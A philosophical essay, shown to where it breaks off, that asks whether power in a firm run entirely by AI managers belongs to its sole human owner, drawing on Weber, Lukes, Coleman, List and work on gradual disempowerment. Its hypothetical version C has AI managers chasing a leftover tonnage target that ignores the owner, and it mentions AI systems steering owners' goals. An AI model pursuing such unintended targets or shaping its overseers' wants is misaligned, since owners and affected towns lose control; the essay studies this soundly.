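# Does Power in AI-Run Firms Belong to Their Human Owners? Oligarchy, Loss of Control and Individualism about Organisations

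## What does it mean to say that an AI-run firm's power belongs to its owners?

An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make and carry out the ordinary decisions, whoever owns it. If such firms become common, few people will have any part in running companies, which raises two different fears. One is power concentration, in which a few humans hold most of the ability to decide what happens (an oligarchy, when those few rule). The other is loss of control, in which no human can steer AI systems or the institutions they run. Which fear fits depends partly on how the technology turns out, and partly on an older question in social theory, whether an organisation has any power beyond that of the people in it. Those who think it has none can quickly conclude that if the staff leave and the owners stay, the firm's power stays with the owners.

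A hypothetical freight company has a single owner and no human staff. AI systems set its prices, plan its routes, buy its self-driving lorries and sign its contracts. It is the only regular carrier for several small hill towns, and any shop there that loses its deliveries will close. The owner holds every share, so she has the legal right to take the profits, appoint or dismiss the managers, sell the company or shut it. She wants a decent income, but she also wants the towns to keep their deliveries, even at some loss to her. The example has three versions.

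- In version A, the AI managers do what she would want. They run the hill route at a loss, though she has never given an order about it.
- In version B, the managers pursue profit as a stand-in for her wants. They drop the hill route once it loses money, and her income goes up.
- In version C, the managers' decisions answer to nothing she wants. They chase a target for tonnage moved, left over from the testing of the software, and keep or cut the hill route as the tonnage requires. She may still make money in a good year, as a by-product.

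In all three versions, the owner neither directs the decisions nor understands them. Even if she read the contracts, she could not say why the managers signed one and turned down another. Her legal position is also the same. The versions differ only in alignment with the owner, where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what a given person or body wants. Alignment with the owner does not guarantee alignment with the towns, which do well in version A only because this owner happens to care about them.

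The reductive reading is the claim that the company's power is nothing over and above the power of its remaining human owner. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. An organisation's power is the power of the individuals in it.
2. AI systems are not such individuals.
3. The owner is the only individual left in the company.
4. So the company's power is hers.

Premise 1 gets its appeal from methodological individualism, the doctrine that social events should be explained by the actions and attitudes of individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* traces the doctrine from Max Weber to J.W.N. Watkins. Because a doctrine about explanation does not obviously establish who holds power, the premise needs its own defence.

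Margaryan defends premise 2 in *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool*, but also warns that dependence on these tools may diminish people's autonomy and agency. Someone can therefore accept premise 2 and still doubt that the person using the tool is in charge. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) reject the premise. They hold that certain advanced systems are no longer mere instruments of existing institutions and have become "de facto centers of power", and they propose treating such systems as a fourth kind of actor beside people, the state and enterprises. Since they already count enterprises as actors separate from people, they seem to reject premise 1 too.

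Premise 3 is true of the freight company by stipulation, but it is less clearly true of real firms. Engineers at the supplier of the AI models can change how the managers behave, and a bank that lends to the company can attach conditions to the loan. It is unclear whether such people are "in" the organisation, but if they are, the argument implies that they hold some of the power too.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is weaker than it looks. The premises establish that the company's power equals the owner's, but not how much power either has. Two people could therefore reason correctly from them to different conclusions about version C. One could start from the company's ability to close the shops of a whole town and infer that the owner must be very powerful. The other could start from the fact that the owner's wants make no difference to where the lorries go, and infer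 that the company has little power and merely has large effects, as a flood does.

### A claim about words and a forecast

The sentence "the power is hers" can express two different claims. The first is definitional. On this view, only humans can hold power and an organisation is just humans in some arrangement, so any power the company has must belong to its one remaining human. The sentence is then true in versions A, B and C. No discovery about the managers could count against it, because it is not a claim about how they behave.

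The second claim is a forecast that owners will keep control of what their firms do as AI systems take over running them. A world full of version C companies would refute this forecast but would not affect the definitional claim.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that, unless AI is misaligned, the slow replacement of human work and judgement will probably leave power concentrated among some humans rather than take it from all of them. His reasons concern who receives the income from capital and how few leaders would have to coordinate. Someone who thinks that firms are agents in their own right, with powers no individual has, could accept all of these reasons. An individualist could also agree with Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who expect in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans in general will lose their influence, because individualism doesn't guarantee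 that software will serve its owner.

The trouble starts when people treat the second claim as certain because the first is. Taken as a definition, "the owners will hold the power" doesn't imply that anybody will be able to get the hill route reopened, though it sounds like a prediction that somebody will.

### Power as an ability

How far the definitional claim can be right depends on what power is, which theorists have long disagreed about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) sorts many of the definitions into two families. Power-over is getting others to do what they would not otherwise do, as in the political scientist Robert Dahl's formula. Power-to is a capacity to act or bring something about. Hanna Pitkin, Peter Morriss and the later Steven Lukes all define power in this second way, and for Lukes it is a potentiality that its holder may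 never use. Several writers treat power-over as a kind of power-to, namely the ability to impose one's will on others. The freight company has both kinds, since it can move goods and can make a shopkeeper accept its terms.

In the owner's case, it makes sense to treat power as an ability to bring about outcomes, because she might have that ability in one version of the example and lack it in another. The alternatives would give the same answer in every version. If power existed only when exercised, she would have none, since she directs nothing in the example. If legal title were power, she would have all of it.

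Power in this sense is different from benefit. The political theorist Brian Barry drew the line with two quantities, which Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, set out before criticising the use that others have made of them. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is the increase in that probability if you do try:

luck = P(she gets it, if she does not try)

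decisiveness = P(she gets it, if she tries) − P(she gets it, if she does not try)

Some invented figures show the difference between luck and decisiveness. Suppose that in version A the hill route has a 95 per cent chance of surviving whether or not the owner speaks up. Her luck is 0.95 and her decisiveness is zero. In version B the chance is 5 per cent if she stays silent and 60 per cent if she complains, so her luck is 0.05 and her decisiveness is 0.55. She is much less likely to get her way in version B, but her own effort makes more difference there. Barry, however, judged an actor's power by the range of opposition she could overcome, not by her decisiveness in a single case. The owner in version A may therefore still be powerful, if her word would be enough to save the route even when others opposed it.

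Keith Dowding, who built on Barry's work, measures an actor's power by how likely she is to get what she wants, if she acts, across all the situations that differ from the real one only in the other actors' preferences. In version A, the result depends on whether the AI managers count as actors. If they do, we have to consider situations in which they are determined to close the route, and the owner might not prevail in those. If they are equipment, their disposition to serve her is held fixed, like the lorries' engines, and the test counts her as powerful. Much of the effect of Premise 2 of the reductive argument therefore comes from deciding what the test holds fixed, before anyone has looked at what the owner can do.

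Lukes and Haglund object to how Dowding uses the distinction between power and luck. Dowding calls capitalists "systematically lucky" when the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund answer that capitalists constrain governments simply by carrying on their business, and that chance is not a plausible explanation when outcomes keep matching one group's interests. The owner in version A fits their point fairly well. The managers serve her rather than the shopkeepers because property law made the company hers, which did not happen by chance. But it doesn't follow that she could change anything. The objection shows that an arrangement can favour someone for reasons that have to do with power, and that those reasons may lie in the past or with other people.

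They also argue that every definition of power carries moral and political commitments, including definitions offered as purely analytic. If so, saying that only humans hold power is a choice. Much of the case for it is that it keeps the owner in view when the courts and the press assign blame. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that saying a system "decided" something makes responsibility look less clear than saying that a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations.

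That is a respectable motive, but responsibility is not power either. A legislature could make the owner pay for every accident in version C without giving her any means of preventing the next one. Dowding describes the opposite mistake, the blame fallacy, which is to infer from some people's powerlessness that powerful people are stopping them. When a hill shop closes in version C, the shopkeeper is certainly powerless, but it doesn't follow that anyone used power against him. Lukes and Haglund note that credit can be misplaced in the same way. Local people could be very grateful to the owner in version A for a route she has never thought about.

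Finally, legal rights are distinct from power. The owner has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, over everything the company does. Real authority is effective control over which decision is taken, and different people often hold the two in firms with human managers as well. Her rights to dismiss, sell and close may also give her reserve power, the ability to intervene without directing ordinary decisions. Such a right is evidence of an ability, often good evidence, but not proof, because exercising it may not produce the result she wants. In version C, for example, the lorries may not come even if she orders the hill route reopened.

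### Who loses power, and to whom

"Disempowerment" needs the same care, because it can apply to the shopkeepers, the owner or the whole species. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of it. He focuses on AI systems that actively seize power. He sets aside cases in which humans use AI to disempower other humans, or in which the world becomes too complex for people to steer, but his distinctions are useful for those cases too.

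Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. Not all power over others disempowers them. For example, a basketball coach who directs the team with its consent and for its good does not dominate the players. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social ties. Humanity as a whole is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. Rule by a single human dictator would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a dictator's whims are still human influence.

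Bales also points out that it is an easy mistake to infer from "AI systems will be able to do a great deal" that "humans will be able to do less". Power over others is always held over somebody, so one party's illegitimate gain is another's loss. But one party can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes more able to do things, and so do the patients. Similarly, the freight company can get much better at moving goods without taking anything from the hill towns, though it does take something from them when it becomes their only carrier and can dictate terms.

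In the freight example, the owner's role matters differently for each of the three forms. If the lorries stop, the people in the hills are equally incapacitated whether an owner wanted this or a leftover tonnage target caused it. In a version A company with a harsher owner, the townspeople are plausibly dominated, because they live under her illegitimate power. In version C, it is unclear whether the owner dominates them, the AI managers do, or the word applies at all. Disenfranchisement needs a larger scale, so suppose that companies like this one ran most of the economy. If they were all version A, a small class of owners would shape the future, and humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, however little say everyone else had. If they were all version C and the owners had no effective way to step in, humanity would be disenfranchised.

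So two kinds of loss need separate names. In the first, people lose power relative to other humans, as the townspeople do in the world of version A companies. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns of this kind of loss when it describes the political disempowerment of "almost" all humans, since a few would gain power. In the second, all humans lose power, including the owners. Kulveit and colleagues' term "relative disempowerment" can be confusing here, because they use it for a case of the second kind, in which humans stay rich but lose economic influence relative to AI systems.

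In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) also treat control as relative. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they hold that one must always ask who has it and at what level. One group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. In this sense, the shopkeepers in version A have already lost control of something they care about. Under the narrower usage, control is lost only when no human can steer, so it has not been lost as long as the owner can.

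Chin and colleagues add that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it, since disruption alone is enough. So ruling out a machine doesn't show that the power is the owner's, though the reductive reading seems to offer only those two candidates. The managers in version C did not pick their tonnage target and may be unable to change it. If the owner cannot change it either, the company may keep deciding which towns get deliveries without any human or AI controlling how it decides.

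## Does individualism about organisations put the firm's power in its owners' hands?

The first premise of the reductive argument relies on methodological individualism. Weber and Watkins gave the best-known versions of that doctrine, and both had in mind organisations full of people. When a company has one owner and no staff, their reasoning gives much less direct support than it seems to for the claim that the company's power is hers.

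### The doctrine and Lukes's criticism

Weber's individualism comes from his view of what sociology is for. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* defines sociology as a science that interprets social action to explain its course and effects. Weber counts behaviour as action only so far as the person attaches a meaning to it, and he thinks only individual human beings do this. To understand what a state or a business corporation does, a sociologist must therefore treat it as the result of particular people's acts and of how those acts fit together.

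Weber did not want to abolish talk of corporations. Lawyers may find it convenient, even indispensable, to treat a corporation as a person with rights and duties. Weber also thought that ordinary people's belief that states and companies exist has a powerful influence on what they do. A shopkeeper pays the freight company's invoice because he takes the company to be a real creditor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber's individualism is a by-product of his focus on action. He gave priority to action because a researcher can grasp the reasons behind it, and to individuals only because they alone have intentional states, which are states of mind about something, such as beliefs and wants.

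Watkins (1957), in *Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences*, describes methodology as a set of rules that prohibit some wrong moves without guaranteeing good ones. His own rule is strict. If an economist explains inflation by full employment, Watkins calls the explanation "half-way". A "rock-bottom" explanation would deduce the inflation from statements about individuals' dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations with one another. The rule rests on the view that human beings are the only "moving agents" in history. The only alternative he recognises is that superhuman agents or factors are at work. According to Petri Ylikoski's (2017) handbook chapter on individualism, the individualists distrusted historical laws that override what people do, as well as loose talk about the goals of nations and classes, and they took human agents to be the only irreducible source of purpose in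 social life.

Steven Lukes, whose views on power came up earlier, attacked the doctrine in the 1960s. Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, starts from some truisms that nobody denies: society consists of people, and institutions consist of people plus rules and roles. He then points out that these truisms do not settle how to explain anything. That depends on which facts count as facts about individuals, and he sorts the candidates by how much society each presupposes:

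- genes and brain states, which presuppose none
- aggression and gratification, which presuppose a mind but no institutions
- cooperation, power and esteem, which presuppose some social setting, though no particular institution
- cashing cheques, saluting and voting, which presuppose particular institutions

An individualist who excludes the last group has to reject most of the explanations that sociologists and anthropologists give. Including it means giving up very little, because describing someone as cashing a cheque already assumes that banks exist. Hodgson, in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism*, finds a similar ambiguity between explaining things by individuals alone and by individuals plus the relations between them. Most individualists accept relations, as Ylikoski notes, and think the rule is still worth having because it restrains obscure theorising about structures.

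That concession weakens the case that power lies with the owner, because nothing in the more credible version of the doctrine singles out the person who holds the shares. If relations and institutions belong in the explanation, so do the freight company's contracts, its property rights and the way its software turns orders into journeys. Watkins's own formula also includes people's physical resources.

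### Explaining an event and having power over it

Methodological individualism is, in Lukes's phrase, "a prescription for explanation". Suppose that a hill route closes in version C, in which the managers chase a tonnage target left over from testing. An individualist would explain the closure by citing the engineers who left the target in the software, the owner who bought it, the customers whose heavier orders drew the lorries elsewhere, and the judges and police who uphold property rights. The explanation could be complete and we still wouldn't know whether anyone could get the route reopened, because that depends on what would happen if somebody tried.

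Individuals' actions can explain an outcome that no individual controls. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts an example from Friedrich Hayek in which people walking through a wood each take the easiest way. Each one treads down the undergrowth a little, which makes the same way easier for the next, and eventually a path forms. The explanation is entirely individualist, because a person took each step for a reason. But no walker decided where the path would run, and one who disliked its course could do little to change it by walking elsewhere.

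Hayek, one of the best-known defenders of individualism, thought it should make people more modest about planning. In his view, economists who reason about the unemployment rate or the interest rate easily come to believe that they can steer those quantities, because they forget the millions of separate decisions behind them. He therefore took individualism as a reason to doubt that anyone was in control, while the reductive reading infers from it that somebody must be.

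Lukes also puts power among the facts that presuppose a social setting. If he is right, the owner's power is never a fact about her alone. The claim that she can save the hill route is a claim about how other parties, including the bank, the courts and the AI managers, would respond to her. An individualist therefore has to look at the managers before crediting her with that power.

He might instead give up on explanation and return to the truism that the company consists of people, arguing that its power must therefore consist of theirs. But Lukes's full truism was that people fill an institution's roles, and in the freight company software fills nearly all of them. A whole can also do things none of its parts can. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, notes that only an orchestra can play a Mozart symphony and only a corporation can declare a stock dividend. He adds that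 a corporation may aim at a level of sales that no manager or board member favours, because the figure was a compromise between them.

Stoutland's examples have less force when a company has a sole owner, because she can hold a shareholders' meeting alone and has no one to compromise with. In matters decided at that meeting, her decision and the company's are hard to tell apart. But the reductive reading still faces a problem, because the managers make the decisions that matter to the hill towns.

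### Are the AI managers "moving agents"?

Watkins offered a choice between human beings and superhuman factors, but AI managers fit neither category. People built them from ordinary materials, yet they may have aims of their own. Whether an individualist should trace the company's conduct to its owner depends heavily on whether the AI managers count as individuals.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a definition that can be applied to them. An intentional agent, according to List, is something within an environment that has:

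1. representational states, which encode how it takes things to be
2. motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be
3. a capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of the second in the light of the first

The managers keep track of loads, prices and roads, have a target, and send lorries out accordingly, so they seem to meet all three conditions. List does not claim that every automated device does. He excludes robotic floor cleaners, for example, and allows that weaker systems may be best viewed as advanced tools. He also disagrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that something is an agent if we can usefully and copiously predict its behaviour by treating it as one. List accepts such success as good evidence that something meets the three conditions, but he thinks it is an agent because it meets them. The evidence that the freight company's managers are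 agents would be strong on either view, since the best way to predict where the lorries will go next month would be to ask what moves the most tonnage.

If the managers are agents, the reduction ends with them. A follower of Watkins can explain why the hill route closed by citing what the managers believed about loads and what they were trying to achieve, and that is already a rock-bottom explanation. The owner appears in it only as someone who once bought some software. Version A gives the owner a larger part in the explanation, because there the managers aim to do what she would want, and that aim can't be described without mentioning her, but the decision to run the lorries at a loss is still theirs.

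A defender of the reductive reading could object that companies have always acted through others, and that we still trace what they do to the humans involved. List answers that humans constitute a group agent, whereas they typically only cause an AI system to exist and start running. What a board decides is determined by what its members think and do under its rules, though the decision need not match what any of them thinks. Suppose three directors agree to open a new route only if demand is steady, the road is safe and a bridge can bear the lorries. Each director doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the route, but for each condition, two directors believe it is met. If the board votes on the conditions one at a time, it will accept all three and open a route that every director privately opposes.

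In that example, the board's decision still depends entirely on the directors' opinions. AI managers' decisions do not depend on human attitudes in this way, since two such systems could pursue different targets even if every human had exactly the same beliefs and wants in both cases. List concedes that he has no theorem about AI to match the formal results about groups. He replies that those results were needed only because a group's attitudes are fixed by its members' attitudes, which makes it tempting to think that the group's attitudes are nothing more than the members'. That temptation does not arise with AI systems. List argues persuasively that the managers' decisions are not made up of the owner's decisions, but his argument leaves open how far she can influence them.

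Philosophers still dispute whether groups are agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, sets the theory of group agency that List developed with Philip Pettit against Michael Tomasello's research on how humans come to coordinate their intentions. If organisations are only people who have synchronised their intentions, that would support individualism about human firms. But this account would not apply to the freight company, because the only person in it has no one to synchronise with.

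If the managers are not agents, as premise 2 of the reductive argument requires, the owner's best support comes from Weber. He writes that a machine makes sense only through the meaning that its production and use have for human action, as a means or as an end. By that standard the AI managers are like the lorries, and we understand what they are doing by seeing what somebody wants from them. In version A that person is plainly the owner.

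In version C, however, the purpose that makes sense of the tonnage target belonged to the engineers who tested the software, and they finished with it long ago. Weber classes processes that cannot be related to anyone's intended purpose separately, as stimuli or as circumstances that help or hinder what people do. One of his examples is the incursion of the Dollart, a medieval flood on the North Sea coast that may have set off migrations. He insists that lacking meaning in this sense does not make such events less important. A Weberian who denies that the managers are agents should therefore probably class the closing of the hill route with the flood, as an event that affected the towns and the owner but that no one brought about. The same would be true of many of the contracts the company signed that year.

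It is also uncertain whether Weber himself would have excluded the AI managers. He thought a sociology of the relations between humans and animals was possible in theory, to the extent that we can understand animals' behaviour. His restriction to human beings therefore rests partly on the limits of our understanding, and it might not apply to AI managers that explained their choices in plain language. It would more likely apply to those in the freight example, because even the owner finds their choices baffling.

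Neither answer about the managers makes their actions the owner's. List does count owners among those with an "authorising" role, who may bear responsibility for what an AI system goes on to do. But he lists such roles only because the system's actions are not automatically the actions of the people who hold them.

### Can owners lose power without anyone gaining it?

The reductive reading is appealing largely because of the assumption that power must always have a holder, so the owner must keep any power that software cannot hold. One of the best-known individualists in sociology did not think people's power was that secure.

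James Coleman's *Loss of Power* (1973) starts from Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's account of the separation of ownership and control in the modern corporation. Coleman argues that the rights in a resource split into benefit rights and usage rights. A woman who puts her savings into a company keeps the right to a return but gives up the right to decide how the money is used. People make similar trades when they join an organisation, usually because they expect to gain. They are often right, since the company can do more with pooled money than they could do separately. But they also lose power, and Coleman sets out methods for calculating how much is lost across a whole society. He also discusses how people try to get some of it back.

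Coleman's premises were thoroughly individualist. Coleman (1981) describes a framework whose elements are individual persons, not groups or organisations. They act in what they see as their own interest, and their resources are control, or rights to control, over events, actions and things. In *The Asymmetric Society*, Coleman (1982) also examines how corporate bodies gain their rights from natural persons. So a theorist can begin with only individuals, derive every corporate right from them, and still conclude that individuals have lost power. In the freight example, supplying all the capital would not prove that the owner kept control of it.

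A simple voting calculation shows one way in which the loss comes about. Suppose that the freight company has 101 shareholders with one vote each, who decide by majority whether to keep the hill route. One of them, Anna, is decisive only if the other 100 split evenly. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest, the probability of an even split is the number of ways to choose 50 people out of 100, divided by the number of ways in which 100 people can vote:

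P(Anna is decisive) = C(100, 50) / 2^100 ≈ 0.08

So Anna's vote decides the outcome about 8 per cent of the time. In half of those cases she would have got the result she wants without voting, so her chance of getting it is about 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a bystander with no vote. Assuming that the others vote at random is generous to Anna. If each of them has a 60 per cent chance of voting to close the route, the probability of an even split falls to about 1 per cent.

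The other shareholders need not have the power that Anna lacks. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, distinguishes the power that decision rules give each member from the power they give the whole body to act, and changing the rule can reduce both. The table compares three arrangements, again assuming that everyone else votes at random.

| Who decides | Chance that a given voter is decisive | Sum over all voters | Chance that a proposal passes |
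|---|---|---|---|
| A sole owner | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 shareholders, by majority | about 0.08 | about 8 | 1/2 |
| 101 shareholders, unanimously | 1 in 2^100 | almost 0 | 1 in 2^101 |

Under majority rule, the shareholders' chances of being decisive add up to about eight, and under unanimity they add up to practically nothing. Although these sums are not amounts of any substance, they show that the ability to change what the company does can shrink for everyone at once. If the shareholders moved from majority rule to unanimity, each would become far less able to get a new policy adopted and nobody else would become more able, so the company would mostly go on as before. A measure that looked only at blocking would give a different result, because unanimity lets any shareholder veto anything.

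By contrast, a sole owner decides every shareholders' vote, so she loses none of her power through dilution. She can lose it only through delegation, when her resolutions make no difference to what the managers do. She is therefore the best case for the reductive reading. If the reading fails for her, it is unlikely to do better for the 101 shareholders, who have to deal with the same managers and also with one another.

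Coleman thought that corporate bodies received the power that people gave up. A reductionist will reply that a corporate body's gain must be a gain for some humans, most obviously its managers. This is a reasonable reply when the managers are human, though it has never been obvious who gained. According to Mizruchi (2004), many of the social scientists who drew on Berle and Means took the benign view that separating ownership from control had made society more democratic. From the late 1960s, sociologists reopened the question with a series of empirical studies of where the lost power had gone. When the managers are software, the reductionist can say that they gained the power only by accepting that software can hold power, which Premise 2 rules out.

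So perhaps nobody holds the power in version C. The company can have the capacity to close a town's shops without anyone having the capacity to direct it, just as a runaway lorry can demolish a house with nobody steering. Bertrand Russell defined power as "the ability to produce intended effects", a definition that the sociology website Who Rules America recommends as a starting point. If the managers have no intentions and the owner's intentions make no difference, the company in version C produces large effects but exercises no power in Russell's sense. Others may prefer to call this power without a holder, but on either description the shopkeeper has nobody to bargain with.

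The sociologist Richard Emerson gives another reason not to insist on a single holder. He criticised studies that tried to find and rank "the power holders" in a community, because they assume that power is one general thing. Somebody may dominate one person and be subservient to another, and such relations often don't form a single ranking. The freight company dominates the hill shops, but may itself depend on the firm that supplies its AI models. The owner may be able to get a better price from the lorry manufacturer but not affect the routes. "The firm's power" may then consist of several relations, with the owner holding power in some, the supplier in others, and perhaps nobody in the one that matters most in the hills.

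### Does it help that the owner started it all?

Someone who thinks the owner holds the power could argue that she founded the company, chose the software and switched it on, so whatever the managers have done since, they have done because of her. List considers a similar argument about responsibility and compares it to the case of parents. Parents do a great deal to make their children who they are, but an adult child is a separate agent, and we do not normally hold the parents responsible for what he does. Someone might doubt the comparison, because parents do not design or own their children. There is a simpler test for power that does not depend on this comparison.

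Suppose that the founder dies and her nephew inherits every share. Her founding act explains the movements of the lorries as well after her death as before. If such an act were enough for power, she would still have it. Her nephew, who founded nothing and had never heard of the hill towns, would have none, though he is now the owner. Nobody who says that the power belongs to the owners can mean that. Companies regularly outlive the people who set them up, and Stoutland counts this permanence among the features that distinguish a collective agent, such as a company or a senate, from a few people who happen to be moving a piano together.

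The retreat is partly right, because founding a company can itself be an exercise of power. If the founder could choose between managers that would keep the hill route and managers that would drop it, and knew which were which, she had power over those deliveries for years to come, even if she died the next morning. In version C she didn't know about the leftover target, so at most she had a power she could not use on purpose.

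But power at the founding is different from power afterwards. Someone who pushes a boulder off a hilltop decides whether it will roll, but once it is rolling she has no more control over where it goes than the people below. The living owner may have much more control than that, since she has legal rights that a dead founder lacks. If so, her power comes from those rights and their effects, and she would have the same power if she had inherited the company last week.

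### What happens when the owner changes

The nephew's inheritance suggests a more general test: change the owner and see whether the company's conduct changes. The principle behind it comes from Christian List and Kai Spiekermann's *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science* (2013). They agree with individualists that facts about individuals fix all the facts about organisations, but they think the better explanation is sometimes at the level of the organisation, when a pattern would persist even if the individuals changed. So if a firm behaves the same under any owner, facts about the owner do not explain its conduct.

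The three versions of the freight company come out differently:

- In version A, if the nephew cares only about money, the managers will drop the hill route soon after he inherits. Facts about the owner do explain the company's conduct.
- In version B, the profit-seeking managers will drop an unprofitable route for the aunt, the nephew or a pension fund, provided that the owner leaves them alone. Her particular wants explain nothing about where the lorries go.
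- In version C, the managers chase tonnage under every owner, and again facts about her explain nothing.

Ownership probably does matter in version B, since the managers would hardly seek profit if nobody were entitled to it. But that is a fact about the institution of ownership, and it holds whoever the owner is. An explanation that cites it relies less on this woman and her attitudes and more on the sort of social fact that Watkins wanted to explain in terms of individuals.

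The test also needs a limit on who counts as "any owner". An owner who would sell all the lorries would change the company's conduct in every version, including C. The test should therefore compare this owner with those that such a company might realistically have, behaving as such owners usually do. If most of them would have stepped in to save the route, then this owner's silence partly explains why it closed, and the explanation includes a fact about her.

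Ylikoski is sceptical of the general approach, which borrows from the philosophy of mind the idea that one higher-level property can be realised in many lower-level ways. He argues that philosophers disagree about which properties count as individual and what a reduction would be, and he expects the debate to yield little practical guidance. These are good reasons to doubt that the approach will settle the dispute over individualism. They are weaker objections to this modest use of it, because we can ask what the company would do under the nephew without a theory of reduction. An individualist could fairly complain that the test identifies what makes a difference without showing how. In the freight company, though, the detailed mechanism the individualist wants would consist mostly of software.

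Another reason for care is that the test concerns what explains the company's conduct, which may be a poor guide to what the owner could do. In version A she passes the test because her wants shape everything the managers do, yet in the figures invented earlier she gained nothing by speaking up. In version B she fails it, although a complaint from her did a good deal for the hill route. A critic who inferred from the failed test that she is powerless would be making much the same mistake as an individualist who inferred from "only people act" that she has power, since neither has found out what the managers would do if she complained.

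## Do owners have power over decisions they neither direct nor understand?

The owner of the freight company could test whether her managers would listen by complaining, but she may never feel the need. The hill route keeps running in version A, her income has gone up in version B, and she has good years even in version C. Brian Barry and Keith Dowding's work on luck gives a reason not to treat any of these outcomes as a sign of power.

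### Getting what she wants

Lukes and Haglund explain Barry's view with an example. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will more often see outcomes it likes. That makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful, and its luck could end if American interests changed.

In version B the owner's income is luck of this sort. The managers seek profit, the law makes the profit hers, and she happens to want a decent income. The managers would keep making profits even if she lost interest in money and wanted to run the company as a charity. She is also unlucky in a way her income doesn't show, because she wanted the hill towns to keep their deliveries and the managers have stopped them. In version C even her income is unreliable, since the tonnage target could just as easily lead the managers to fill the lorries with heavy,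 loss-making loads.

Dowding suggests that people who do well out of a system are powerful, rather than only systematically lucky, if they can respond when somebody challenges their interests. For the owner, the result of this test depends on who the challenger is. If a regulator capped freight prices, the managers in version B would fight the cap, and her income would look well defended. But the managers might also decide to put all the profit into new lorries for the next ten years, because that promised more profit in the end. She would then need to respond to the managers herself, and she may have no protection against them.

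Barry and Dowding offer different theories. Barry objected to Dowding's use of his work, and Dowding (2003) replied in *Resources, power and systematic luck*.

Lukes and Haglund object that such accounts define power too narrowly, by restricting it to deliberate interventions that change other people's incentives. Their objection has some force in the hill towns. The shopkeepers in version B might save the route if they protested together, but each fears that the company would punish whoever spoke first, even though nobody has threatened them. According to Lukes and Haglund, failures to organise often result from this indirect kind of power, which can be more effective when nobody uses it deliberately. That is a good reason to say that the shopkeepers are under somebody's or something's power and that the owner profits from it, but a weaker reason to say that she has power over the decision,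 because she wanted to keep the route and the shopkeepers' silence helped to close it.

### What she could do if she chose

The philosopher Alvin Goldman and the political theorist Peter Morriss both approached power by asking what a person could bring about if she chose, and whether she must know how to do it. A locked safe shows why the knowledge matters. A person who doesn't know its three-number combination can still make the movements that would open it, so in one sense she can open the safe, but in a more useful sense she can't. If each number runs from 0 to 99, there are a million combinations, and at ten seconds each she might have to turn the dial day and night for almost four months.

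The owner in version C is in a similar position. The software probably contains a setting that would replace the tonnage target with a better one. She has the legal right to change it and might need only a minute to type the change, but she doesn't know the target exists. Trial and error would be even harder than with the safe, because she would have to wait months to see what each change did, and a bad one could bankrupt her.

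But the knowledge doesn't have to be her own. Someone who can call a locksmith knows a way to open the safe. Similarly, if the supplier's engineers would find and replace the target at the owner's request, her ignorance of software would cost her little more than a fee. Her ability in version C therefore depends on whether anyone she can reach understands the managers well enough to change them as she wishes. The example stipulates only that she lacks this understanding herself, and leaves open whether someone else has it.

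In version B the owner knows what to do, which is to complain. In the figures invented earlier, the hill route has a 60 per cent chance of surviving if she complains and 5 per cent if she stays silent. But she can complain only if she learns in time that the managers mean to close it. Suppose she has a 50 per cent chance of hearing about it, and always complains when she does:

P(route survives) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325

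Her willingness to complain now adds 27.5 percentage points to the route's chances instead of 55, so not knowing what the managers are doing has halved her influence. It doesn't reduce her influence in version A, where the managers act on what she wants without prompting.

### If she changed her mind

The last section changed the owner and looked at whether the company's conduct changed too. For control, the more relevant test is to keep the owner and change what she wants. One simple measure is:

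responsiveness = P(route stays open, if she wants it open) − P(route stays open, if she wants it closed)

In version A, the route has a 95 per cent chance of surviving if she wants it open. If she came to prefer the money, the managers would close it just as reliably, so its chance of surviving would be 5 per cent. Her responsiveness is the difference between these chances, 0.90. Her decisiveness was zero because Barry's measure varies only her efforts and holds what she wants fixed.

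In version B, responsiveness is zero if she stays silent and 0.55 if she speaks up. In version C, it is zero even if she speaks up, because the tonnage figures determine the decision.

Supposing that the owner changes her mind also separates version A from a case that looks exactly like it from outside. Suppose the managers keep the hill route open because the engineers who built them were fond of hill towns. The owner gets what she wants 95 per cent of the time, but she would get the same route if she wanted it closed. She could own either company for years without learning which one she had. In this second case she has a powerful friend, as Mexico does, whereas the managers in version A are more like servants because their aim changes when hers does.

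But the change of mind has to start with the owner. If the managers first chose a route and then persuaded her to like it, the company's conduct would match her wants perfectly, even though they had influenced her and she had not influenced them. Chin and colleagues describe how people who spend long periods with recommender systems and AI-generated content can drift towards goals that conflict with their deeper ones, and experience the new goals as their own. The same could happen to an owner who gets all her news of the company from its managers.

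Chin and colleagues also require that the goals a person in control sets and achieves are not "a foregone conclusion". Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because the sun would come up anyway. The owner in version A meets this condition although she does nothing, because it requires only that "someone or something" be acting to secure the goal, and the route survives because the managers keep working at it. A householder with a good thermostat controls her bedroom's temperature in much the same way while she sleeps.

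On their account, whoever is in control needs four things:

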